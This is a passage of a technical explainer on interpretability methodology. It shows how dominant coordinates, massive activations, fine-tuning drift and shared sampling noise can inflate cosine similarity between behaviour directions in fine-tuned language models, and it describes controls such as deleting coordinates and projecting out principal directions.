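# When cosine similarity between directions in fine-tuned language models reflects dominant dimensions rather than shared behaviour

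## Directions, fine-tuned models and cosine similarity

A large language model represents text as vectors, long lists of numbers that change from layer to layer. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such models work internally, often summarise a behaviour as a direction among those vectors. For example, when the model refuses a request or flatters the user, its internal state shifts in a particular direction. Many models are now made by further training the same original model, and researchers compare their directions by cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1. A value near 1 may mean that the models share whatever produces the behaviour, but it can also occur because a few of the numbers in the vectors are so large that they determine the result, or because the further training shifted every model the same way regardless of what each was trained to do.

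### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes one vector per token, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as its input and adds its output back to the stream. The stream is therefore the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector has the same number of entries, *d*, at every layer. This number is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, and tens of thousands in the largest models. Below, "activation" means the value of this vector at one layer, for one token or averaged over several. For instance, Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled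 Language Models despite Rotation*, averages over the last eight tokens of a prompt.

In theory, the individual entries, or coordinates, have no meaning by themselves. Every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream through matrices, so one could rotate the whole space, rotate all the matrices to match, and have a model that behaves exactly as before with different numbers in every coordinate. Coordinate 1,512 can therefore represent different things in two models trained separately from scratch, even if they behave alike. A cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other would be close to meaningless.

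### Why fine-tunes of one base are comparable

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, the base model, on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is cheaper: it leaves each original weight matrix *W* alone and trains a correction made of two thin matrices,

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where *B* has *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows, so that the correction can write to the layer's output in at most *r* directions. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, fine-tune with *r* = 32. For a square matrix of width 4,096 that means training 262,144 numbers and leaving 16.8 million untouched.

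With either method, fine-tuning starts from the base model's matrices and therefore from its coordinates. Rotating the space would require a coordinated change to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. Such a rotation leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so training does not favour it. Coordinate 1,512 of the fine-tuned model therefore still roughly corresponds to coordinate 1,512 of the base model.

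The evidence mostly suggests that directions carry over between models with the same base. Tsatsos describes an experiment in which Kissane and colleagues built a dictionary of recurring directions from the activations of the base model Mistral-7B, then used it to reconstruct the activations of the chat model made from it. The reconstruction preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary built from the chat model itself. The same method worked poorly on Gemma v1 2B, so the result does not hold for every model. Tsatsos also cites MacDiarmid and colleagues, who studied models deliberately trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. A direction that detected the trigger in one of these models also worked in others with the same base, but not in models with a different base.

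### Three ways to compute a direction

The idea that a behaviour corresponds to a direction is an empirical hypothesis. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reviews the evidence and concludes that the hypothesis holds for some features, including sentiment and refusal, but that the strong claim that models represent everything this way is almost certainly false. Researchers who rely on the hypothesis have to extract the direction, and their choice of method determines what else it captures besides the behaviour.

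Write $h_m(x)$ for the activation of model *m* on text *x* at some chosen layer, with $h_0$ for the base model. The difference-of-means direction stays within one model. It needs a set *P* of texts that show the behaviour and a set *N* of texts that do not:

$$v_m = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h_m(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h_m(x).$$

Tsatsos computes a "safety direction" this way, contrasting prompts such as "How can I kill a person?" with prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?" To compare several fine-tunes, a researcher computes $v_m$ separately in each.

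The model-difference direction compares a fine-tune with its base on the same texts *X*:

$$\delta_m = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \bigl(h_m(x) - h_0(x)\bigr).$$

These texts do not have to relate to the behaviour. Hunter and colleagues use 50 neutral prompts, assuming that whatever a fine-tuned model has learned will appear as a general shift from the base model.

The two subtractions cancel different things. Suppose fine-tuning adds one fixed vector *s* to every activation. In $v_m$, *s* appears in both means and cancels, but in $\delta_m$ it remains in full, mixed with whatever the behaviour contributed. Real shifts vary somewhat from text to text, so in practice the cancellation in $v_m$ is only partial. A difference of means has the opposite weakness because it keeps any separation between *P* and *N* that the base model already had. If the base model separates them by topic or tone,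 every fine-tune inherits that separation, and their directions would agree even if training had no effect. The base model's own difference-of-means direction is therefore a natural baseline for comparing the others.

A third kind of direction is the weight vector *w* of a linear probe, a classifier that scores an activation *h* as $w \cdot h + b$ and classifies the behaviour as present when the score is high enough. Because training chooses *w* to separate the classes, it tends to discount coordinates that vary a lot for unrelated reasons, so *w* can point well away from the difference of means computed on the same data. Comparing probes across models also requires consistent units. Tsatsos trains his probes on rescaled activations, so he divides each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation before comparing two probes.

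### Cosine similarity and the usual yardstick

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones, and it does not depend on their lengths. Its square is easier to interpret because it gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. For a cosine of 0.5, that share is only a quarter.

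The cosine between two independent random directions in *d* dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√*d*. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the standard derivation. If both vectors have length 1 and the axes are rotated so that the first vector lies along axis one, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's *d* coordinates sum to 1, and all have the same average because the direction is random, so each averages 1/*d*. By symmetry, the coordinate itself averages 0. For *d* = 4,096 the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, which corresponds to angles within about a degree of perpendicular. By this standard, a cosine of 0.3 is nineteen standard deviations from zero, and almost any cosine a researcher measures will look highly significant.

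The derivation needs a space in which no direction is special. A version in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) explicitly assumes that the coordinates are independent, average zero and all have the same variance. Real activations badly violate these conditions. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) discuss Tim Dettmers's finding that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In their own small model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer exceeded Dettmers's threshold for an outlier.

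This should not happen if coordinates are arbitrary, because a large feature should then be spread thinly over all of them. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah ruled out the normalisation step between layers and rounding error as causes. They suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this with a small model that did not develop the effect when trained with plain gradient descent.

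Unequal variances make chance cosines scatter more widely around zero. Coordinates with a non-zero average cause a worse problem because they shift the centre of the scatter, so even unrelated sentences come out similar. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) describes this problem for raw activations. In both cases, 1/√*d* underestimates how large cosines can be by chance, so researchers have to estimate the chance level from the model they are studying.

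### Dominant dimensions

A dominant dimension is one whose values or variance far exceed those of the rest. Other terms for it are "outlier dimension" and, in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), "rogue dimension". The word "dimension" refers to two things here, and a correction that works for one can fail completely on the other.

The simpler case is a single large coordinate. Suppose two vectors each have 4,096 independent random entries of typical size 1, and the same coordinate is then set to 64 in both. That coordinate adds 4,096 to the dot product, while the products of the other entries mostly cancel. Each squared length is about 8,190, so the cosine is roughly 0.5, almost all of it from that one coordinate. A value of 20 instead of 64 would still give a cosine of about 0.09, nearly six times the standard deviation for independent random vectors. Dividing every coordinate by its own standard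 deviation fixes this by bringing the large coordinate down to the scale of the others.

A dominant principal direction is harder to spot than a dominant coordinate. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. These directions need not line up with coordinates. For example, activations might have variance 1,000 along a direction that weights all 4,096 coordinates equally, and variance 1 along every perpendicular direction. Each coordinate then has a variance of about 1.24, so no single coordinate stands out. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation doesn't help, because it shrinks them all by the same factor. Removing the dominance requires the full covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together.

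When directions lie mostly within the span of a few principal directions, their cosines tend to be much further from zero by chance. *SteerCheck* (2026), a method for auditing directions that researchers use to control models, includes a comparison with random directions drawn only from the span of the top eight principal directions. The derivation above applies within that span with *d* = 8, so the cosine between two unrelated directions there has a standard deviation of about 0.35.

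### Three explanations of a high cosine

If directions from several fine-tunes of one base model have high cosines with one another, dominant dimensions may be the only reason. The fine-tunes plausibly share these dimensions because they inherit them from the base model. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) reports that the three largest outlier dimensions of GPT-2 survived fine-tuning on a range of tasks, although the Pythia models in the same study had far fewer that recurred. Both kinds of subtraction remove a coordinate that is large but constant. But if a large coordinate varies and the number of texts is limited, its average over *P* will differ substantially from its average over *N* by chance. If the researcher then uses the same texts for every fine-tune, which is otherwise good practice, this difference will tend to recur in each model with the same sign.

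With fine-tuning drift, the directions agree because training did move the models the same way, but that movement has nothing to do with the behaviour. Hunter and colleagues use "drift" for changes that appear across many fine-tunes whatever trait the training targets. The training text itself may be one source. In a side experiment, they fine-tuned copies of a Llama model on ordinary answers written by three other models, without targeting any trait. For two of the three, the copy moved clearly towards the habits of the model that had written the answers. Drift threatens model-difference directions most, for the reason given above. If a common part makes up 70% of each vector's length and the remainders are unrelated, the cosine is 0.7², or 0.49.

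Researchers usually hope that high cosine similarity between directions reflects a common behavioural axis, meaning one direction that carries the behaviour in all the models. Removing this direction from the activations should weaken the behaviour, and adding it should strengthen it. The best-known claim of this kind concerns emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. Fine-tuning could create such an axis or make more use of one already in the base model. In both cases the claim is causal, and cosine similarity only measures an angle, so the claim also needs evidence from interventions.

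These explanations do not exclude one another. Drift can run along a dominant coordinate, in which case deleting the coordinate removes both, and a behaviour may legitimately depend on a dominant dimension. Models can also share a behavioural axis even if the cosine drops after a correction. Suppose that shared drift accounts for half the squared length of each of two model-difference directions, a common behavioural axis for a fifth, and unrelated components for the remaining three tenths, with all the parts perpendicular. The cosine is 0.7, of which drift contributes 0.5 and the behavioural axis 0.2. Subtracting the drift lowers the cosine to 0.4, because the behavioural axis makes up two fifths of the remaining squared length.

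## Token embeddings: how a few coordinates decide a cosine

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each coordinate, so anyone who has the two vectors can see exactly which coordinates a value comes from. Moving the denominator inside the sum gives

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}c_i,\qquad c_i=\frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

where $c_i$ is the contribution of coordinate *i*. A contribution is positive if the two entries have the same sign and negative if they don't, and it is large only if both entries are large compared with the lengths of their vectors. A cosine of 0.6 in 4,096 dimensions might consist of thousands of contributions averaging 0.00015. It might also consist of one contribution of 0.6 and 4,095 others that cancel. Researchers usually publish only the total, which is the same in both cases.

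### The effect of a shared large coordinate

Suppose that $u/\lVert u\rVert$ and $v/\lVert v\rVert$ have the same entries in a small set *D* of dominant coordinates, and that *D* holds a share *r* of the squared length of both *u* and *v*. Each coordinate in *D* then contributes the square of its entry to the cosine, and these contributions add up to *r*.

The other coordinates have squared length $(1-r)\lVert u\rVert^2$ in *u* and $(1-r)\lVert v\rVert^2$ in *v*. If ρ is the cosine computed on those coordinates alone, their dot product is $\rho(1-r)\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert$, so they contribute $(1-r)\rho$. The full cosine is therefore

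$$\cos(u,v)=r+(1-r)\rho.$$

The earlier example used two vectors with 4,096 independent random entries of typical size 1, except for one large shared coordinate of 64. If that coordinate is 100 instead, each vector has a squared length of about 10,000 + 4,095, so *r* is 10,000/14,095, or 0.71. The remaining coordinates are unrelated, so ρ is close to 0 and the cosine is about 0.71. Deleting the large coordinate lowers the cosine to about 0. Because *r* depends on the square of the large value, it rises quickly. A value of 192 would give *r* = 0.90, and 637 would give 0.99.

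Now suppose the remaining coordinates do have something in common, with ρ = 0.3. The full cosine is 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.3, or about 0.80, so a difference of 0.3 between a related and an unrelated pair shrinks to 0.09. Any component that all the vectors share has this effect, whether or not it lies in a few coordinates. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, a study of emotion in a speech model, Kuli (2026) found that two unrelated recordings had a cosine of 0.71 in the embeddings used for scoring. That left only about the top quarter of the scale for real differences, so Kuli subtracted the mean embedding before making any comparisons.

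If the shares differ, or the dominant values do not match, the formula needs two more quantities. Let $r_u$ and $r_v$ be the two shares and *a* the cosine computed within *D*. Then

$$\cos(u,v)=a\sqrt{r_u r_v}+\rho\sqrt{(1-r_u)(1-r_v)}.$$

Dominant coordinates can hide similarity as well as create it. If the large coordinate is 100 in one vector and −100 in the other, *a* is −1 and the example's cosine becomes −0.71. If only one vector has the large value, the first term nearly vanishes and the second shrinks, so a ρ of 0.3 gives a cosine of about 0.16.

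Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2025) prove in *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* that if the same number is added to the same coordinate of two arbitrary vectors, their cosine tends to 1 as the number grows. If the number is added to a different coordinate in each vector, the cosine tends to 0. They also measured the effect in SigLIP, a model that turns images into vectors. Across pairs drawn from 64 unrelated photographs, the tokens with the largest values had a mean cosine of 0.89, compared with 0.26 for ordinary tokens. If the remaining coordinates of these extreme tokens are about as similar as ordinary tokens are, the formula implies that shared large values account for about 85% of the extreme tokens' squared length.

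### Token vectors in four early transformers

In *All Bark and No Bite*, William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel measured how much each coordinate contributes to the cosine between token vectors. They ran 85,000 tokens of English Wikipedia, in 128-token passages, through BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four transformers released in 2018 and 2019. Each has 12 layers and vectors of 768 coordinates. At every layer, they drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens and averaged each coordinate's contribution over the pairs. These averages add up to the mean cosine of two random tokens, which would be near zero if the vectors pointed equally in all directions. The results for the final layers are as follows.

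| Model | Mean cosine of random tokens | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | Variation left after removing one | Variation left after removing three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT | 0.37 | 69% | 70% | 21% | 21% |
| RoBERTa | 0.75 | 66% | 95% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet | 0.88 | 97% | 98% | 3% | 2% |

By comparison, Word2Vec and GloVe, two older systems that give each word a single fixed vector, had a mean cosine of 0.10 to 0.13, and no single coordinate contributed much more than a tenth of it.

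In XLNet, the most extreme case, the top coordinate averages 180 in the final layer, while the others average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. If the top coordinate were exactly 180 for every token, *r* would be about 0.99, and the cosine of two random tokens would be at least that high on average. The measured mean cosine is a little lower, presumably because the coordinate varies from token to token.

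The last two columns of the table concern which pairs are more similar than others. Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top coordinates, recomputed every cosine and squared the correlation between the new and old values. A large but constant coordinate adds much the same amount to every cosine, so the other coordinates determine the ranking, whereas one that averages zero but varies widely can decide which tokens look alike while adding little to the mean. GPT-2's top coordinate is mostly of the first kind, since it supplies 76% of the mean but removing it preserves 82% of the variation. In XLNet a single coordinate determines both the mean and the variation. The paper's results for removing five coordinates are identical to those for three in every transformer layer, which looks like a copying error.

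The effect is weak in the initial embedding layer, where removing the top coordinate preserved 99.9% of the variation in three of the four models. It grows unevenly with depth. With five coordinates removed, the mean cosine between random tokens was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model.

In all four models, the dominant coordinates respond strongly to full stops, to the first position in the passage, or to both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first-position tokens have a mean cosine above 0.99 whatever the words are, compared with 0.62 for pairs of tokens elsewhere. The cosine between such vectors therefore mostly reflects the tokens' position.

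Timkey and van Schijndel then tested whether the rest of the vector held information that the dominant coordinates had obscured. They used four datasets of human similarity ratings, covering 4,577 pairs of English words. They averaged each word's vector over 200 to 500 sentences, then correlated the cosines between paired words with the human ratings. Standardising the vectors, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, improved the correlation in every layer except the early layers of BERT. Earlier researchers had found that agreement with human ratings collapsed in the later layers, and some had concluded that those layers discard general meaning in favour of the training task. After standardisation, the later layers agreed with the ratings at least as well as the middle ones.

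Other corrections were less dependable than standardising. Subtracting the mean alone helped a good deal in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates also have very high variance. Removing the top seven principal components worked for most layers but left the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 poorly correlated with the ratings. Removing one component worked better for RoBERTa, and no number of components helped GPT-2's final layer much. Replacing each entry with its rank within the vector improved every layer, though usually by less than standardising. Subtracting a common mean from the activations does not change a direction that is already a difference of means, so standardising affects such a direction only through the division by the standard deviation.

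These models are old and small, but later work has found similar coordinates in other models. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) reports a mean cosine of 0.46 between random vectors from wav2vec2, a speech model, and finds a few coordinates with disproportionately high means. The size of the problem depends heavily on the model family. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where one or two principal components can account for most of the variance in the middle layers. In Llama-3-8B, the largest values reach only 30 to 40, and it takes hundreds of components to account for the same share of variance. A threshold for flagging suspicious cosines in one family could easily be wrong for another.

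### Sentence vectors and the removal of principal directions

Deleting coordinates shows that they supplied the cosine, but doesn't by itself show that they made it less accurate or that they were special, since deleting any coordinates changes the result a little. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, addressed both points with 19 text encoders, models that turn a sentence into one vector. They ranged from small systems trained for search to general language models with seven billion parameters. For each encoder, Parupudi scored sentence pairs from seven datasets by cosine and 18 other measures, then compared the scores with human labels, such as similarity ratings, using Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores.

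Parupudi divided the encoders by the share of total variance in their highest-variance coordinate. This share exceeded 1% in nine encoders. In GPT-2, the worst case, it was 41%, and pairs of random sentences had a mean cosine of 0.996. The best alternative measure beat cosine by an average of 0.055 on these nine encoders and 0.001 on the other ten. On the nine, the best measures limited the influence of a single large entry, for example by comparing ranks or adding up absolute differences.

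To test whether the dominant directions were responsible, Parupudi projected out the top principal directions and rescored everything. Removing one direction raised cosine's mean Spearman correlation on the nine encoders from 0.324 to 0.364, and removing ten raised it to 0.417. All nine improved. As cosine improved, the advantage of the alternative measures shrank by 38% after removing one direction, 76% after five and 87% after ten. On the other ten encoders, removing ten directions lowered the correlation by 0.014, so their leading directions evidently carried useful information.

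The comparison with random removal makes this result convincing. When Parupudi instead removed ten random perpendicular directions, averaging over five draws for each encoder, the alternatives' advantage on the nine encoders fell only from 0.055 to 0.049, or about 10%. So the improvement depends on which directions are removed, and losing ten dimensions out of several hundred or more has little effect in itself. As Parupudi points out, the top directions may contain more than the excess variance, so the experiment does not prove what caused the poor scores.

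### When a dominant coordinate survives subtraction

The token and sentence results concern raw activations, but a direction is a difference between averages, so subtraction should eliminate many dominant coordinates. The largest values in language models are massive activations, which, according to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), occur in a handful of coordinates at a single token position and hardly change from one input to another. A constant value cancels in a difference-of-means direction, and also in a model-difference direction if fine-tuning doesn't change it. Therefore, even when dominant coordinates cause a high cosine between raw activations, this is weak evidence that they cause a high cosine between directions. They can do so only if they remain after the subtraction, which can happen in several ways.

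The coordinate's mean may differ between the two sets of texts for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. Suppose its value is 1,000 at the first token and zero at every other token, and the researcher averages activations over the whole text. If the texts in *P* are all 50 tokens long, the coordinate averages 20. If those in *N* are 40 tokens long, it averages 25. The difference of −5 comes entirely from text length, but it appears in the direction for every fine-tune. If the rest of each direction has norm 5, *r* is 0.5, and two otherwise unrelated directions have a cosine of 0.5. A difference in the number of full stops could have a similar effect. Leaving out the first token, or reading activations only at matched positions, removes the difference caused by the first token.

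More generally, any difference in how the two sets were written can enter the direction, even if it is spread over many coordinates. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines directions that separate prompts framed as tests from prompts framed as real use. Two directions built with the same wording around the task had a cosine of 0.9995, even when the tasks differed. Changing the wording lowered the cosine to 0.37. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect in directions for six supposedly distinct properties. The mean differences lay mostly along one principal component, which the study interprets as a signal that someone had modified the prompt. Probes trained on the same properties in Qwen3-235B were nearly perpendicular, with a mean absolute cosine of 0.05. The formula still applies in both studies,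 with *r* as the share of squared length along the common component, but deleting large coordinates might not reveal that component.

Fine-tuning may also rescale the coordinate. A change that is the same on every text cancels when a direction is computed within one model, so rescaling mainly affects directions computed as the difference between two models. If a value of 1,000 grows by 1%, the direction has an entry of 10 in that coordinate, which could easily exceed every other entry. The published evidence suggests that the changes are usually small. Sun and colleagues found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) that the values and positions of massive activations stayed largely the same when developers trained LLaMA2 and Mistral models to follow instructions. The one exception was Mixtral-8x7B, where the massive activation at the newline token disappeared. *Systematic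 Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same stability in LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B. But "largely the same" is compatible with a shift of 1%, so researchers need to measure the change in their own models.

The last possibility is sampling noise, the chance difference between *P* and *N* described earlier. With *n* independent texts in each set, the sampling variance of coordinate *i* in the difference of means is

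$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_i^2}{n}=\frac{2\sigma_i^2}{n},$$

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that coordinate, assumed equal in the two sets. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves the corresponding result for the whole vector when only one set is random: the total variance is the sum of the coordinates' variances divided by the number of random samples. Either way, noise accumulates where variance is highest.

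Suppose one coordinate out of 4,096 has a standard deviation of 50, the others each have a standard deviation of 1, and each set contains 100 texts. Even if the two sets do not differ, the expected squared entry in the large coordinate is 50, while the other 4,095 together contribute about 82. The large coordinate therefore holds about 38% of the expected squared length of a direction that is pure noise.

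If each fine-tune gets its own sample of texts, this entry contributes zero to the cosine on average. Reusing the same texts tends to give the entry the same sign each time, and can also repeat the noise in every other coordinate. Two fine-tunes that barely differ from their base will process the same texts in almost the same way, so their directions can have a cosine close to 1 even if the texts in *P* and *N* differ only by chance.

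*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) compares a model with quantised copies, which store the same weights at lower precision. Varshney extracted a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct using 89 harmful and 89 harmless prompts, then repeated the procedure in an 8-bit copy with the same prompts. The cosine between the two directions was 0.9999. When Varshney split the prompts in half and extracted a direction from each half in the original model, the cosine was only 0.9825 on average. The cosine with the 8-bit copy was higher because both directions came from the same prompts and so shared most of their sampling error. Their sampling error could differ only where the effect of quantisation varied from prompt to prompt.

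In this case the noise was small because harmful and harmless prompts are very far apart. Let *g* be the distance between the two class means divided by the typical standard deviation of a coordinate. Varshney gives the expected cosine between directions from two separate halves of the data as approximately

$$\frac{1}{1+4d/(n g^2)},$$

and measured values of *g* between 33 and 61 across the layers of the Qwen model. A subtler behaviour could have a much smaller gap. With *g* = 5, *n* = 100 and *d* = 4,096, the formula gives 0.13. Two honest estimates of the same direction would barely agree, while two similar models run on the same texts could still agree almost perfectly.

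Directions built from the same source of data can have an inflated cosine even when the recordings or texts are different. Kuli built directions for anger, happiness, sadness and surprise in Moshi, a speech model that can listen and talk at once. Directions built from the same ten speakers had higher cosines than directions built from two separate groups of five. Kuli attributes roughly a third of the apparent similarity between emotions to speaker identity. With all ten speakers, Kuli also subtracts the same neutral average to build each emotion's direction, so any error in that average enters all four directions. In the extreme case, if the samples were equally large and there were no real differences, half of each vector's noise would come from the shared neutral set, and the cosines would average about 0.5. Using the same control texts for several behaviours has the same effect.

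### Removing the top coordinates

The simplest control follows from the contribution formula. A researcher sorts the contributions for a pair of directions by size and checks how much of the cosine comes from the first few. The researcher then deletes the top *k* coordinates from both vectors, for *k* = 1, 3, 10 and so on, and recomputes the cosine each time. Finally, the researcher deletes *k* coordinates at random, many times, and compares the results.

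In the worked example with one value of 100, deleting the top coordinate lowers the cosine from 0.71 to about 0. Deleting ten coordinates at random almost never has a visible effect, because the chance of deleting the large one is 10 in 4,096. If neither kind of deletion changes the cosine much, a handful of large coordinates did not produce it.

Recomputing the cosine without the large coordinate requires recomputing the vector lengths too. In the version with ρ = 0.3, subtracting that coordinate's contribution from the original cosine leaves 0.09, because the lengths in the denominator still include it. Recomputing the lengths as well gives 0.3, the actual similarity of the remaining coordinates.

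Choosing coordinates by their contributions also biases the test slightly, because deleting the largest positive terms tends to lower any positive cosine. For two vectors with a cosine of 0.5 and no dominant coordinates, deleting the top ten of 4,096 lowers the cosine by about 0.01. The bias grows with *k*, so for larger deletions, choosing the coordinates from separate data is safer, such as by their variance over a reference set of ordinary text. With several fine-tunes, the same coordinates should be deleted from every direction, or differences between the deletions will get mixed up with differences between the models.

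Deleting coordinates cannot detect a dominant principal direction that is spread thinly over all of them. To detect one, the researcher can follow Parupudi and project out the top principal directions of the reference activations, then compare the result with projecting out random directions. A fall in the cosine in either test shows where the similarity came from, but not whether those dimensions affect the model's output. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports that pushing activations along the eight highest-variance directions changed the output only about a fifth as much as pushing along random ones.

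## What the dominant dimensions do, and whether removing them is fair

Deleting the largest coordinates from two directions is fair if those coordinates don't affect the model's behaviour, because a fall in the cosine then shows that the similarity was an artefact. If they produce the behaviour, deleting them removes the similarity the researcher set out to measure. There is evidence for both possibilities, but much of it concerns different kinds of coordinate.

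### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, the 2024 study that named the phenomenon, counts a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. When LLaMA2-7B processes a short sentence, a middle layer holds about 40,000 values, and at most four of them are massive. The largest is about 2,600, and the median is 0.2. The massive values always lie in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only at the first token, and in Mixtral-8x7B they also occur at words such as "and" and "of".

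Massive activations are constant only relative to their size. Over 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. That is under 6% of the mean, but a typical value in the same layer has a standard deviation of about 0.3. Averaging each text over 50 tokens would shrink the 141 to about 3, which is still ten times the typical figure. A massive activation can therefore leave a large entry in a difference of means. If every text starts with the same token, the value there cannot vary, because the first token has no earlier tokens to attend to. Any variation must then come from later tokens such as full stops and newlines.

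The study also tested whether LLaMA2-7B needs its four massive values by setting them to zero at the layer where they first appear. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 5.47 to infinity, and its mean accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values had no effect. Replacing each massive value with its average over 100 texts, rather than with zero, left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 69%.

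The model therefore works without the text-to-text variation in these dimensions, as long as their average values are kept. A difference-of-means direction contains only that variation, because the constant part cancels. The model's collapse when the values are zeroed is therefore not a reason to keep these coordinates in a direction, and the fact that replacing the values with their averages does no harm is a reason to delete them. The evidence is weaker for model-difference directions, which would also include any change that fine-tuning made to the averages. A researcher could test whether that change matters by putting the base model's averages into the fine-tuned model and checking whether its behaviour changes.

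The constant part matters mostly for attention, the component of each layer that moves information between tokens. Attention computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares a token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, then averages their values, giving more weight to closer matches. Once massive activations have appeared, most of this weight goes to the tokens that have them. These tokens, called attention sinks, give attention a default target when no other token is relevant.

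### How massive activations arise

Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the 2024 study, traced massive activations through Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. One or two early blocks, usually feed-forward blocks, write the extreme values into the residual stream. Later blocks add far smaller amounts, so the values persist until blocks near the end cancel them by adding their opposites. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block in layer 2 writes the values and the one in layer 31 cancels them.

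In the early block, the output in coordinate *k* is roughly

$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2,$$

where *h* is the token's normalised vector, *s* is a fixed trigger direction and $\lambda_k$ is very large for a few coordinates. Because the projection is squared, a token that aligns twice as well with *s* gets an output four times as large. The first token aligns well almost regardless of which word it is. It can attend only to itself, so attention transforms it in the same way in every text and moves it towards *s*. In all seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations in first position.

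*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that the values emerge in one layer. In Qwen3-4B, the learned scaling factors in the normalisation step amplify the first token, and the feed-forward block then amplifies it much more. After this layer, the first token's activation points in nearly the same direction whatever the input.

The details of the trigger are in dispute. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that an approximation behind the squared formula roughly held in only one of six models. In their account, the trigger is a single coordinate of the block's input. In LLaMA-3.2-1B this is coordinate 894, which reached 8.8 at the first token in one example while every other coordinate stayed below 2. When they fed the block random vectors, massive activations appeared if the largest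 value was in coordinate 894, but not if they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742. A large value in coordinate 894 makes the output follow one column of the block's final weight matrix, and that column has a few enormous entries.

Both accounts place the pattern in the weights of an early block, which would help explain why fine-tunes that inherit those weights have massive activations in the same coordinates.

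Researchers also disagree about whether models need massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs. Adding a normalisation step after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. Turning off weight decay, which discourages large weights, raised the largest activation to 12,275 without improving perplexity. The size of a massive activation therefore doesn't reliably indicate how important it is.

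Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, argues that massive activations serve a function. He gave small models a separate, protected stream for their final output, and the large values reappeared there, concentrated on the first token. A third model in the comparison, with normalised queries and keys, lost this concentration but predicted text about as well. Together, these results suggest that a model can learn to do without massive activations, but that a model which has already learned to use them will fail if they are removed.

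### How strongly later layers read these coordinates

If massive activations persist through most of the network, later layers must leave them largely unchanged. In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) propose that most of the matrices that read the residual stream give unusually low weight to the coordinates where these activations occur, which they call read-blindness. They studied three Llama models with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters, and Qwen3 1.7B.

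Column *k* of such a matrix holds the weights on coordinate *k*. Let $q_k$ be the squared length of that column divided by the average squared length of all the columns. The blindness score is

$$\frac{1}{1+q_k},$$

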